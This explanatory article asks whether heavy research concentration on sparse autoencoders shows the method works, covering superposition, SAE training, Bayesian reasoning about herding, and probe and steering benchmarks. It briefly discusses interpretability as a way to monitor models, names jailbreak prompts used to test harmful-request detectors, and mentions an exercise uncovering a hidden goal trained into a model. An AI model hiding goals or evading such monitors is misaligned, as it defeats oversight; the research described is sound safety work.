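# Whether heavy concentration of research on one interpretability method is evidence that the method works

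## Interpretability methods and what their popularity could tell us

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what the quantities inside a trained model represent and how the model combines them into an answer. The field exists because developers create language models with an automatic training procedure, which adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs are good, rather than by writing the rules the models follow. What those numbers encode is an open question even for the people who ran the training. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has called this lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology".

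From 2023 to 2025, a large share of interpretability researchers worked on one method, the sparse autoencoder (SAE). When much of a field's people, papers or money goes to a single method, researchers appear to have confidence in it, but it is an open question whether an outsider should interpret the concentration that way.

Whether a method's popularity is evidence that it works matters to anyone who relies on interpretability for assurance about an AI system. In its summary of *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic says it hopes such methods will let developers monitor and steer models from the inside. Regulators and customers who are asked to trust a model because of this monitoring usually can't check it themselves. If they rely instead on the fact that most experts use the method, they need to know how strong that evidence is.

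### Neurons, features and superposition

A neural network processes its input in layers of neurons. For each input, a neuron outputs a single number, called its activation. The list of all the activations in a layer is a vector, and most interpretability methods start from this vector.

A feature is a concept or property that the model represents internally, such as "this text is in Korean" or "this word is plural". Researchers know this definition is loose. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three working definitions and tentatively adopts one. It commits more firmly to the idea that features correspond to directions in the space of activations. The standard illustration uses word embeddings, the vectors that represent words in language systems. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result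 close to the vector for "queen", as if there were a direction for gender.

Some features have their own neuron, but many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated things, which makes them harder to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in an image classifier that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, and another in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

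One hypothesis for why this happens, called superposition, is that the network stores more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over many neurons. An example with two neurons and five concepts shows how this could work. Four of the labels below come from the blog post *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*; the fifth label and the numbers are added here for illustration. The five concepts are arranged like the spokes of a wheel, 72 degrees apart, and the two neurons record the horizontal and vertical position of each spoke's tip.

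| Concept present | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| dog | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| apple | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| heart | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| eye | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| car | 0.31 | −0.95 |

Neuron A is polysemantic. It outputs one value for both apple and car, and another for both heart and eye. But the two neurons together can identify every concept. The reading for each concept is how far the neurons' activity points along that concept's spoke (the dot product), minus 0.31, with negative results set to zero. When only "dog" is present, the dog reading is 0.69 and the other four are zero.

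The scheme breaks when concepts coincide. If "dog" and "heart" are both present, their activations add up to (0.19, 0.59), which points along the apple spoke. The apple reading is then 0.31 and the readings for dog and heart are zero, so the network registers one absent concept instead of the two that are present. The harm depends on how often this happens. If each concept appears independently in one input in a hundred, any given pair coincides in one input in ten thousand, and the network gains three extra concepts while making only occasional mistakes. Elhage and colleagues found this trade-off in tiny trained networks. Given five features and two dimensions, a network whose features were often present kept the two most important and dropped the rest. As the features became rarer, it stored more of them, with some interference. They also wrote that it was "very unclear" what to generalize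 from this to real networks.

Polysemanticity and superposition are easy to confuse, but polysemanticity is something researchers observe, and superposition is one explanation for it. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists three other ways polysemanticity can arise. In the simplest, a network stores two features in two neurons, and the features' directions are at right angles to each other but tilted 45 degrees from the neurons' axes. Both neurons then respond to both features, even though the network has no more features than neurons.

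### Sparse autoencoders and linear probes

If superposition is right, looking at neurons one at a time is the wrong way to read a network. A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to recover the directions that represent features from the activations alone. It is a second, smaller network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few items from a large learned dictionary. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the basic version, which has three parts.

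The encoder takes an activation vector $x$ and produces a much longer list of numbers, the sparse code, with one entry for each dictionary item:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e)$$

Here $W_e$ and $b_e$ are learned weights and offsets, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the original vector by adding up the dictionary items in the amounts given by the code:

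$$\hat{x} = W_d f(x) + b_d$$

Each column of $W_d$ is one dictionary item, a direction in activation space. Training adjusts all of these numbers to make the following loss small:

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \alpha \sum_i |f_i(x)|$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term grows with the total size of the code, which pushes most entries to zero, and $\alpha$ sets how much weight this term gets relative to the error. If $\alpha$ is too high, the code loses information, and if it is too low, so many items are active at once that a human can interpret little from them.

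The wheel shows what the sparsity term does. Suppose the dictionary already holds the five spokes, each of length 1, and the input is "apple". One unit of apple reconstructs the input perfectly, but so do 1.62 units of dog plus 1.62 units of heart. Both descriptions have zero reconstruction error, but the sparsity sum is 1 for the first and 3.24 for the second, so training favours the single concept. For the same reason, the autoencoder misreads an input that really does contain both dog and heart. The method therefore depends on features being rare, as superposition does.

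Real SAEs are far larger. Bricken and colleagues took a layer of 512 neurons, recorded its activations on 8 billion data points, and trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 items. Nobody supplies labels, so researchers work out afterwards what an item stands for, largely by looking at the inputs that activate it. They often call the items "features", which assumes that the items match the features the model uses. The loss cannot establish that, since it measures only reconstruction and sparsity. Bricken and colleagues reported that they had looked for an easily measured number that would show whether the autoencoder was working, and had not found a satisfactory one.

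A linear probe is a simple classifier for one property that the researcher picks in advance, such as whether a request is harmful. The researcher collects labeled examples, records the model's activations on them, and fits one weight per neuron so that the weighted sum is high for harmful requests and low for harmless ones. Anyone can then test the probe on examples it has not seen. Much of the appeal of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is that it might find a concept nobody thought to label, which a probe can't do. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) recommend starting with a well-tuned probe when the target is known, and considering an SAE when a reusable vocabulary would help with discovery or with comparisons across many questions.

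### What a popular method might be right about

"The method works" can mean at least three things, and popularity might support one of them without touching the others.

The popularity of an interpretability method could be evidence that its premise about networks is true. For sparse autoencoders (SAEs), the premise is that models store sparse features as directions, and store more features than they have neurons. Bricken and colleagues were agnostic about whether models are composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) have since reported, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, that ordinary neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features.

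Saying that a method works can also mean that its published findings are true, for example that a given dictionary item tracks Korean text, or that a particular set of items carries out a particular computation. But a correct description of an item doesn't show that the model uses it. Lamsiyah and colleagues report a case from Makelov and colleagues in which researchers edited a model's activations along a chosen direction and the answer changed as predicted. The edit had worked by activating a pathway that was dormant in normal operation, so the explanation of the model's ordinary behaviour was wrong.

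Saying that an interpretability method works can also mean that it is useful for safety work. Researchers can test this on a downstream task, meaning one they can state and score without mentioning interpretability, such as detecting harmful requests. Success counts only if the method beats a simpler one, called the baseline. For many tasks, the obvious baseline is a linear probe.

Whether superposition is true and whether SAEs are useful are separate questions. An SAE could give a handy monitor even if superposition were false, because a direction can be predictive without being a unit that the model computes with. Superposition could also be true while SAEs recover the wrong directions, or recover the right ones but take more resources than a probe. So when someone cites the size of the SAE literature as evidence, it matters which claim they want it to support. A researcher who adopts the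 method has probably formed some view about whether it will yield findings, but may have taken superposition on trust and never tested whether SAEs are useful.

### The question in odds form

The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a 25 percent chance is odds of 1 to 3. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, takes a simple form in odds:

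$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not } H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)}$$

Posterior odds equal prior odds times the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the observation $E$ is if the claim $H$ is true than if it is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) gives an example. The odds that a randomly chosen American alive at the start of 2000 died during that year were about 1 to 114. People aged 75 or over made up 57 percent of those who died and under 6 percent of those who lived. Learning that the person was 75 or over therefore multiplies the odds of death by about ten, to roughly 1 to 11.

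Let $H$ be one of the three claims about a method, and let $E$ be the observation that the field has concentrated on it. Suppose $H$ is the claim that the method is useful, and an outsider starts with odds of 1 to 3 that it is true. If fields gather around a method like this 60 percent of the time when it is useful and 30 percent of the time when it isn't (the percentages are invented), the likelihood ratio is 2 and the outsider should move from 25 percent to 40. If they gather 60 percent of the time either way, the ratio is 1 and the outsider should stay at 25 percent. The denominator, how often a field gathers around a method that does not work, is hard to estimate because studying the popular method alone doesn't reveal it.

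That quantity depends on why people joined. Imagine that each researcher tries the method privately, and adopts it with probability 0.6 if it works and 0.4 if it does not. One adoption has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Ten independent adoptions multiply to $1.5^{10}$, about 58, which would take the outsider from 25 percent to 95. Suppose instead that one researcher tried it and the other nine followed. The total for any pair, X and then Y, is

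$$\frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X, H)}{P(Y \mid X, \text{not } H)}$$

where X and Y stand for the two adoptions. If Y would have followed X just as readily into a method that fails, the right-hand factor is 1. Nine such followers leave the ratio at 1.5 and the outsider at 33 percent. They need not be slavish for this to hold. A follower who copies only four times in ten still adds nothing, provided it is the same four in ten whether or not the method works.

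A method's popularity is weaker evidence that it works when researchers herd, meaning they choose the method because others did, without independent evidence that it works. Free software, a supervisor's interests or an available grant would also draw people to a bad method about as well as to a good one. If whoever wrote the software or the grant had tested the method first, that test is evidence, but it counts only once, however many people join. Adoption can still add evidence when researchers have been in contact. Someone who reads the original paper, tries hard to break the result, fails and then joins has added evidence, because they would have been less likely to join had the method been bad.

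The calculation should also count researchers who considered the method and rejected it. With the same invented numbers, each rejection has a ratio of 0.4 to 0.6, or two thirds, so ten independent rejections exactly cancel ten independent adoptions. Rejections are hard to observe because researchers rarely publish papers about methods they decided not to use.

Bricken and colleagues note that another group investigated SAEs independently, in work that culminated in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. This is some evidence that the technique was a sensible thing to try, but little evidence about superposition, because both groups took up the technique in response to the same 2022 paper on toy models.

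### Choices and results

A researcher's choice of method is indirect evidence that the method works, because it reflects what the researcher knew at the time. Research results can be more direct evidence. A well-run comparison between an SAE and a probe, for example, tests how useful the SAE is, and the result carries the same weight even if the experimenter took up SAEs purely to get a job.

The two kinds of evidence overlap, so it is easy to count the same thing twice. If fifty people adopt a method because one paper impressed them, an outsider who has already counted that paper should add only what else the fifty knew, perhaps from unpublished trials or from using the method. That may add little for a reader with good access to the results, but a reader with no access may have almost nothing except the researchers' choices to go on.

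The number of teams that choose a method also affects how many positive results it produces. Suppose a hundred teams each test a useless method once, and each test has a 5 percent chance of appearing to succeed by luck. About five tests will appear to succeed, and if the other teams publish nothing, the literature will contain only successes. With ten teams, the same method would probably have produced one success or none. A count of positive papers is therefore hard to interpret without the number of attempts, which for a fashionable method is large and mostly unrecorded.

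## How sparse autoencoders came to dominate, and how they did when tested

Sparse autoencoders were more than ten years old when interpretability researchers began training them on the activations of large language models. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (Peng, Movva et al., 2025) describes work from 2011 and 2014 that trained them directly on images, where dictionary items came to represent things like edges. LessWrong's index page *Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs)* lists an interim report on the language-model approach, dated 13 December 2022. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* followed on 5 October 2023.

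That paper used a language model with a single layer, so it was unclear whether the technique would work on a large one. In April 2024, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) reported that the company could now train dictionaries of several million items without trouble. In May, Anthropic published results on Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models, and briefly released "Golden Gate Claude", a chatbot that brought up the Golden Gate Bridge in every conversation because the company had strengthened the dictionary item for it. OpenAI published its own scaling study that year. Google DeepMind released a large free collection of SAEs called Gemma Scope, and another group released Llama Scope, for a model made by Meta. In December, Neel Nanda, who leads DeepMind's interpretability team, spoke at a workshop of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS about how good the evidence for the technique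 was. The abstract of Nanda (2024), *Sparse Autoencoders*, called the technique "a big focus" of recent work.

DeepMind's team largely stopped basic research on SAEs in March 2025, for reasons given below, but papers kept coming. Of the 138 SAE studies that Lamsiyah and colleagues surveyed, 1 dates from 2023, 18 from 2024, 53 from 2025 and 66 from 2026, even though their search ended on 12 October that year. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, a paper on how to use SAEs to steer models, came out in November 2026.

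### How concentrated the field became

There is no good count of the share of interpretability research that went to SAEs. The available figures either don't include the total amount of interpretability research or measure something slightly different.

The best figure for the number of researchers is Anthropic's April 2024 estimate that the world had perhaps 50 full-time positions in mechanistic interpretability, the part of the field that tries to reverse-engineer a model's computations. Anthropic's team held 17 of them, but not all 17 worked on SAEs, because the team also had groups working on attention and on circuits. The estimate also leaves out part-timers and most students.

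Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that their yearly paper counts should not be read as a growth curve. They concentrated their search on 2024 to 2026 and dated each paper by the version they selected, so a 2024 preprint published at a conference in 2025 counts as 2025. Not all of their 138 papers support SAEs, since they include studies of rival methods, such as Arora and colleagues' work on neurons, which undercuts the premise behind SAEs.

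The only evidence on spending is a partial estimate. Christopher Potts, a Stanford linguist and AI researcher, has estimated that training the Gemma Scope SAEs would cost between $210,000 and $350,000 in computing time at cloud prices, excluding the cost of running the underlying model and storing its activations.

If the shares were known, a single number could summarise them. The effective number of methods is

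$$N = \frac{1}{\sum_i s_i^2}$$

where $s_i$ is the share of the field's effort that goes to method $i$. Four methods with equal shares give 4, and one method with everything gives 1. Shares of 60, 20, 10 and 10 percent give $1/(0.36 + 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.01)$, or about 2.4, so a field with four methods on paper has little more variety than one split evenly between two.

The formula is useful even with partial information, because the largest share mostly determines the result. If SAEs had 60 percent of the effort (an invented figure), the effective number would range from about 1.9, if a single rival had all the rest, to just under 2.8, if many small rivals divided it.

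The answer depends on what counts as one method. Researchers have produced many variants of the SAE, which differ mainly in how they force the code to be sparse. If the 60 percent in the example were split evenly among three variants, counting them separately would raise the effective number from 2.4 to 5.6. That would be misleading, because the variants share a premise and would all fail if it were false. To judge how exposed a field is to one mistake, we should count methods as one if they would fail for the same reason.

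Without figures for SAEs' share of interpretability research, the remaining evidence is researchers' accounts. Potts recalls that from late May 2024 to late March 2025, people said "mech-interp" when they meant only SAEs, and junior researchers were baffled to hear there were other approaches. His group works on a competing family of methods, which gives him a reason to notice. But DeepMind's team, which had joined the rush to work on SAEs, also wrote that much of the interpretability community had put a lot of energy into them.

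### Why researchers joined

SAEs attracted researchers partly because there was evidence for them. Two groups had independently found dictionary items that people could interpret, and the technique had also worked on large models, which was not guaranteed. Anthropic had also checked whether a model responds to the directions an SAE finds. Jack Lindsey switched items off or doubled them in a four-layer model and compared the damage with that from other changes to the activations. The items mattered more than chance would predict. The result was preliminary, but it should shift an outsider's view because the experiment could have come out the other way.

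None of this compared SAEs with a simpler method on a practical task. Golden Gate Claude was a vivid demonstration, but Anthropic did not compare it with the obvious alternative of telling the chatbot to talk about the bridge. In August 2024, Potts wrote publicly that the convergence on SAEs looked premature because they had no record of successes that would justify neglecting the other options.

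Other things that drew researchers to SAEs would have drawn them about as much if the method were bad. Gemma Scope provided free trained SAEs that few university groups could have afforded to train themselves, and a website called Neuronpedia let anyone look up the text that activates a given feature. A student could start on an SAE project in an afternoon. But the free tools also made the method easier to test, and both of the large probing studies described below used Gemma Scope.

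Adrià Garriga-Alonso, in *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, attributes much of the topic's popularity to Nanda's charisma and to the many excitable young people Nanda was mentoring. It is sensible for newcomers to work on what a good mentor knows, but ten students who join on one mentor's judgement add little evidence beyond that judgement, for the reason given earlier about followers. Prestige probably had a similar effect, since Anthropic had about a third of the field's full-time positions and its ideas got attention whether or not they had done well on any benchmark.

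SAEs also gave researchers metrics to improve. Every training run yields a reconstruction error and a measure of sparsity, and a new variant that does better on one at the same level of the other is publishable. In April 2024, Anthropic wrote that its team was generally excited by any change that consistently cut the training loss by at least 1 percent. It added that this work "didn't grapple with loss not being the ultimate objective we care about". Researchers can keep improving these metrics for years without learning whether the method is useful.

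No one knows how much each of these factors contributed, because the record consists of a few participants' recollections. It is clearer that most of the rush came before anyone had run a large comparison against simple baselines, so the results of one can't have prompted it.

### DeepMind's test on harmful requests

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on DeepMind's interpretability team reported such a comparison. They wanted a task that other people cared about and where they thought SAEs might have an advantage. They chose detecting harmful intent in a user's request, including requests disguised with a jailbreak, which is text that tricks a model into complying.

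The team expected an SAE to help because an ordinary linear probe is dense, meaning it uses the whole activation vector, and can pick up accidental patterns in its training data. They reasoned that a probe restricted to one or a few dictionary items would be less prone to this. If the items match real concepts, the restricted probe should detect a concept such as "danger" or "violence" and keep working when the style of the prompts changes. The team therefore tested the probes on kinds of prompts absent from training.

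| | Training data | Held-out data |
|---|---|---|
| Sources of prompts | HarmBench (harmful), Alpaca (harmless) | AdvBench (harmful), a set of harmless prompts that look toxic, an internal chat dataset |
| Jailbreaks | "AIM", a role play, a "cocky genius" persona, a machine-generated suffix | "Evil confidant", the "Pliny" prompt |
| Rewrites that make a harmful text innocuous | Count the words in it; ignore it as one item in a list | Repeat it in capitals; find synonyms for its key words |
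| Examples | 4,046, plus 1,014 for validation | 3,850 |

The score was the AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. On activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, a mid-sized open model, the dense probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 on the held-out data.

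Probes on a single dictionary item did much worse and could not fit even the training set. Probes on about 20 items fitted it and were nearly perfect on new examples of the familiar kinds, but they did worse than the dense probe on the held-out data. The team had predicted the opposite. They suspected that Gemma Scope's SAEs had been trained on too little chat data, and training them further on chat data closed about half the gap.

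The team also ran a dense probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations to see whether the SAE was discarding information. With the original Gemma Scope SAEs, using the reconstruction lowered the probe's score by 0.002 on familiar kinds of prompt and by 0.048 on the held-out ones. So the SAE had discarded information relevant to harmful intent, but tests on familiar kinds of prompt barely revealed the loss.

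Before the main experiment, SAEs helped the team find flaws in its data. One of the SAE features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, because only the harmless dataset contained questions. The researchers removed this and similar quirks, so the dense probe also trained on cleaner data. Smith and colleagues note that this tilts the comparison slightly against SAEs.

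The team concluded that SAEs were unlikely to be a game-changer, made basic SAE research a lower priority, and speculated that the field was "somewhat over invested" in them. It called the one experiment disheartening but not enough by itself to justify a change of course. It also considered that other groups had reported poor results using SAEs to remove dangerous knowledge from models and to steer them, and that the few successes against proper baselines looked niche.

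Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected in the online discussion that the experiment did not test SAEs. Even a perfect SAE, one that split activations into exactly the right concepts with nothing missing, might not make sparse probes generalise better. Marks thought the experiment tested whether classifiers do better when they rely on a few sensible concepts, which might be false whatever interpretability method is used. The objection has some merit, and Smith and colleagues had themselves become unsure whether an ideal SAE should win. The dense probe also scored 0.999, so an SAE probe could at best have tied with it.

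One of the DeepMind researchers replied that a near tie would have been fine, but that the size of the gap counted against SAEs. It suggested that they had failed to find the right concept, either because harmful intent is not a single concept in the model or because the SAEs were bad. That seems the right reading if the claim is that SAEs are useful for safety work. The experiment is much weaker evidence about whether superposition is true.

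### 113 datasets and stronger baselines

A single task may be a poor test, so for *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 datasets. Each poses a yes-or-no question about a piece of text, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a name belongs to a basketball player. To make the alternative to SAEs strong, they used five kinds of classifier on the raw activations, from logistic regression (the usual linear probe) to small neural networks.

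The researchers compared toolkits instead of single methods. They considered a practitioner who tries every available probe, keeps whichever does best on validation data and then applies it to fresh test data. They measured how well this person does with and without SAE probes in the toolkit. Because the practitioner has to choose a probe before seeing the test results, the design avoids a common error, in which someone tries dozens of SAE probes, reports the best test score and often seems to beat the baseline by luck.

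With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. The researchers had expected little there, and moved on to harder conditions where a vocabulary of ready-made concepts ought to help:

- In the data-scarcity tests, training sets ranged from 1,024 examples down to 2.
- For class imbalance, the share of "yes" examples ran from 5 to 95 percent.
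- To simulate label noise, the researchers flipped up to half of the training labels.
- Under covariate shift, they changed the test prompts, for example by translating them into another language or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters.

Validation data is a poor predictor of test performance under label noise or covariate shift, so for these conditions the researchers compared a single SAE probe directly with logistic regression. SAEs gave no meaningful average improvement at any level of data scarcity, class imbalance or label noise, and they often generalised worse under covariate shift. They did better on some individual datasets, but a practitioner couldn't tell in advance which ones.

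Some apparent advantages of SAEs shrank when Kantamneni and colleagues used stronger baselines. SAE probes seemed to do better when they pooled information from every word of a text and the baseline used only the last word, but most of that advantage disappeared when the baseline also pooled across the text. SAEs also seemed good at exposing flaws in datasets. One dictionary item predicted whether a sentence was grammatical about as well as the official labels did, because so many of the labels were wrong. But the researchers found that ordinary probes could reveal similar problems by looking at the texts that activated them most strongly.

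The two studies are not fully independent. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both, and both relied on Gemma Scope, so a defect in those SAEs could have worsened the SAE results in both studies. Kantamneni and colleagues repeated their core results on a Llama model with SAEs from a different group, which makes such a defect a less likely explanation. Neither team had an obvious motive to disparage SAEs, since Rajamanoharan and Nanda had put so much work into them.

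The evidence on steering has shifted more. Steering means changing a model's activations while it runs to change what it writes. In AxBench, a 2025 benchmark from Potts's group covering 500 concepts, prompting and fine-tuning both beat SAEs. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) attributed this result largely to the labels. With a different procedure for deciding what each item stands for, SAE steering matched AxBench's LoRA baseline, a form of fine-tuning that needs less compute. So a bad score can reflect a bad implementation, and some of the early pessimism about steering was too strong. But SAE steering still did not beat that baseline, and in another 2026 benchmark, on making a model answer in a chosen language, Lamsiyah and colleagues report a score of 84.5 for directions taken straight from the activations and 42.3 for SAE directions. The two methods used different layers of the model, which may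 explain part of the gap.

### Why reconstruction error was a poor guide

In December 2025 DeepMind's team judged that it had made significant tactical errors in its SAE work, which had taken up much of 2024. The hope had been that SAEs would provide an interpretable description of any activation, but in the first six months after *Towards Monosemanticity* the team had learned little about whether they could. It had shown that nothing broke at scale and designed variants with lower reconstruction error at a given sparsity. It thought it had learned far more from the tasks, such as the one on harmful requests, and it now recommends that others choose research with such tasks in mind.

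The error is hard to interpret. Nobody expects it to reach zero, and no one knows how low it must be for monitoring a model. An SAE with an error of 15 percent keeps more of the activation vector than one with an error of 20 percent, but no one knows whether the missing 15 percent contains the part that matters. In the harmful-intent experiment, the information that the SAE lost mattered little on familiar prompts but a good deal on new ones.

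Lower reconstruction error can also occur with worse features. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a test on artificial data that researchers generated from 128 known features. A standard kind of SAE recovered 98.4 percent of the features when it could use 20 items per input, but 23.4 percent when it could use 50. Allowing more items makes accurate reconstruction easier, so someone looking only at the error would have had reason to choose 50.

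Interpretability scores, the other popular measure, also have problems. Usually, a language model describes each item, and the score measures how well the description predicts when the item is active. In at least some settings, networks with random weights score about the same as trained ones. A plain average over items can also mislead. Smith and colleagues imagine a dictionary that would get an excellent average because most of its items stand for particular pairs of words, which are easy to describe, even though a small number of unintelligible items do nearly all the reconstruction.

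These measures helped the field grow because they let many people make visible progress at once. They also give outsiders a reason to give less weight to the number of papers, because a paper that lowers reconstruction error would look much the same, and be about as easy to publish, whether or not SAEs were useful.

### Discovery as the remaining case for SAEs

Peng and colleagues argue that the negative results come from tasks in which the researcher names a concept at the start and then acts on it, such as probing, steering and removing dangerous knowledge. Many good tools exist for these tasks, and an SAE starts at a disadvantage because its reconstruction contains less information than the original activations. In the successes, researchers used SAEs to find concepts they had not named in advance. One project, which Movva also led, used SAEs to find which properties of news headlines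 predict how many readers engage with them. In another, Anthropic's researchers looked for the concepts a model represents after it has written the first line of a poem. The machine-learning conference ICML accepted a version of the argument in 2026 as *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*.

DeepMind's team came to a similar view. By December 2025 it regarded SAEs as a powerful tool for unsupervised discovery, but said it had moved away from them because they did not seem useful enough to justify the field's level of investment.

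The distinction is plausible, but Peng and colleagues drew it after seeing the results, so its fit to them is weak evidence for it. Discovery is also harder to score than detection, because a probe is right or wrong about each prompt, while a list of interesting concepts can impress a reader without being better than the list a simpler method would have produced. Researchers who looked for a simpler method have sometimes found one. The question-mark episode is a real example of discovery, but Kantamneni and colleagues got similar findings from ordinary probes. Marks notes that plain semantic search through the training data was a good baseline in an exercise where investigators tried to uncover a hidden goal that researchers had trained into a model.

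Marks puts more weight on using SAEs to remove a known problem when no data isolates it. In one experiment, a classifier that guessed people's professions from their biographies had come to rely on gender. Marks and colleagues had no labelled examples that separated gender from profession, so they could not train a probe for gender. Instead, they looked through the relevant SAE items, judged which ones were about gender and switched those off. Deleting gendered words from the biographies later turned out to work well too. Marks accepts that the task was therefore easier than it had seemed, and is less confident that the technique would work on a harder one, but maintains that almost no other method could attempt the general problem.

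### The retreat from the method

Garriga-Alonso thinks people who now say SAEs don't work have overcorrected. SAEs still leave roughly a fifth of the variation in activations unexplained, and he concedes that they didn't help his own research. But many of the features they find are interpretable, and researchers can account for the unexplained part by treating it as an extra component. If that component matters for some behaviour, they know the SAE has missed something. He sees SAEs as unfinished engineering, with many ideas for improvement still untried, and as the best attempt so far at listing the concepts a model uses.

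That's a fair argument for some people to continue, but it doesn't establish how many should. The negative results also can't settle whether a better SAE would succeed, because Smith and colleagues found it extremely hard to tell a fundamental flaw from a fixable one.

Researchers' move away from SAEs is weaker evidence against the method than the experiments are. Potts observed that most negative evaluations had little effect until influential insiders began to voice doubts, and that opinion then turned abruptly, further than the evidence warranted. Garriga-Alonso also places the turning point at DeepMind's announcement. If many researchers left because one respected team did, their departures are no more independent than their arrivals were, and an outsider should not count each one as separate evidence against SAEs.

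Potts does not think the episode shows that interpretability is in worse shape than the rest of AI. He thinks its researchers agonise more than others about methods and setbacks, partly because they are still working out their goals. He compares them with researchers in post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant, who carried on without declaring a crisis after reports that some supposed breakthroughs came from contaminated data. If he is right, the public retreat from SAEs partly reflects a habit of reporting failures, and researchers elsewhere who have concentrated just as heavily on one method without any such retreat may simply have examined it less.

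## The 2026 return to neurons and the premise behind sparse autoencoders

Researchers built sparse autoencoders because they believed that most single neurons could not be interpreted. The autoencoders' poor results on downstream tasks left that belief largely untested. But in 2026 several groups re-examined the neurons of large language models and reported that they could interpret most of them. If these groups are right, much of the field spent years on a tool for a smaller problem than researchers had thought.

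### How researchers came to distrust neurons

Researchers were initially confident that they could interpret individual neurons. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites studies from 2012 to 2021 that found neurons closely aligned with recognisable concepts. Doubts grew out of the exceptions, and the best-known ones came from InceptionV1, a 2014 image classifier that was a standard subject of study in early interpretability research. The most famous was a neuron that responds to both cats and cars. In the classifier's last layer, researchers could easily interpret almost no neurons.

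Polysemantic neurons can arise in other ways, so better evidence for superposition would be a circuit (a set of connected units that carries out a computation) in which a network stores a concept in unrelated neurons and reads it back out later. In 2019, Nick Cammarata and Chris Olah thought they had found one. A car feature in InceptionV1 seemed to spread into a group of dog neurons, and they thought the network was storing the car there for later neurons to recover. They published the example in the 2020 essay *Zoom In*, and it became a standard illustration of superposition. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata writes that it was the only such circuit they showed and "the only one I ever saw". To his knowledge, nobody has published a second.

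More support came from very small networks. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes one that Anthropic trained to represent 400 features with 30 neurons. In 2023, two attempts to interpret the neurons of language models had little success. Bricken and colleagues scored neurons in a one-layer model from 0 to 14, and the median neuron got 0, meaning that the rater could form no hypothesis about it. In a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI, about 1.7 percent of neurons counted as interpretable by the most generous measure. By then Bricken and colleagues felt that the next main obstacle to interpreting large language models was "engineering rather than science".

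Several models and methods had produced neurons that people couldn't read, so the belief rested on more than one circuit. But there was little evidence about why the neurons were unreadable. SAEs depend on the idea that networks combine unrelated concepts to save room, and the evidence for that idea came mainly from toy networks and one circuit in a real network. If neurons looked confusing because the tools for reading them were poor, better tools would help and nobody would need the dictionary an SAE learns.

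Cammarata is recalling events he took part in, and he now works at Goodfire, a startup with a commercial interest in models being readable. But anyone who knows of a second circuit could refute the claim by pointing to it.

### The old examples with better tools

Researchers used to interpret image neurons with feature visualisation, in which an algorithm adjusts an image until the neuron responds as strongly as possible. According to the Chinese technology site Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (2026), Cammarata thinks this went wrong because InceptionV1's training images contained far more dogs than cars, so the algorithm drifted towards fur and whiskers even when the neuron was detecting something else. Cammarata's team made the algorithm follow the activations that real photographs produce, and looked at what makes each neuron's activation strongly negative.

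The cat-and-car neuron then looked like a detector of V shapes. Fox faces, flames and the water jets of a fireboat all activated it, and round objects pushed its activation in the opposite direction. The "dog" neurons responded to symmetrical things facing the camera. On this interpretation, a car's signal passes through the "dog" neurons to add the information that the car is facing forward. Cammarata reports that no later neuron uses the combination in the way superposition would require.

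Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with architectural improvements that have become standard since 2014, keeping its size and training data the same. In the last layer, 99 to 100 percent of neurons were now easy to interpret. He trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that smaller networks had coarser neurons. For example, a smaller network had one neuron for cars in general, while a larger one had several for particular kinds of car. The original architecture still produces messy deep layers, so the early researchers observed a real effect, but Cammarata thinks they mistook an ordinary failure of learning for a way of storing extra concepts.

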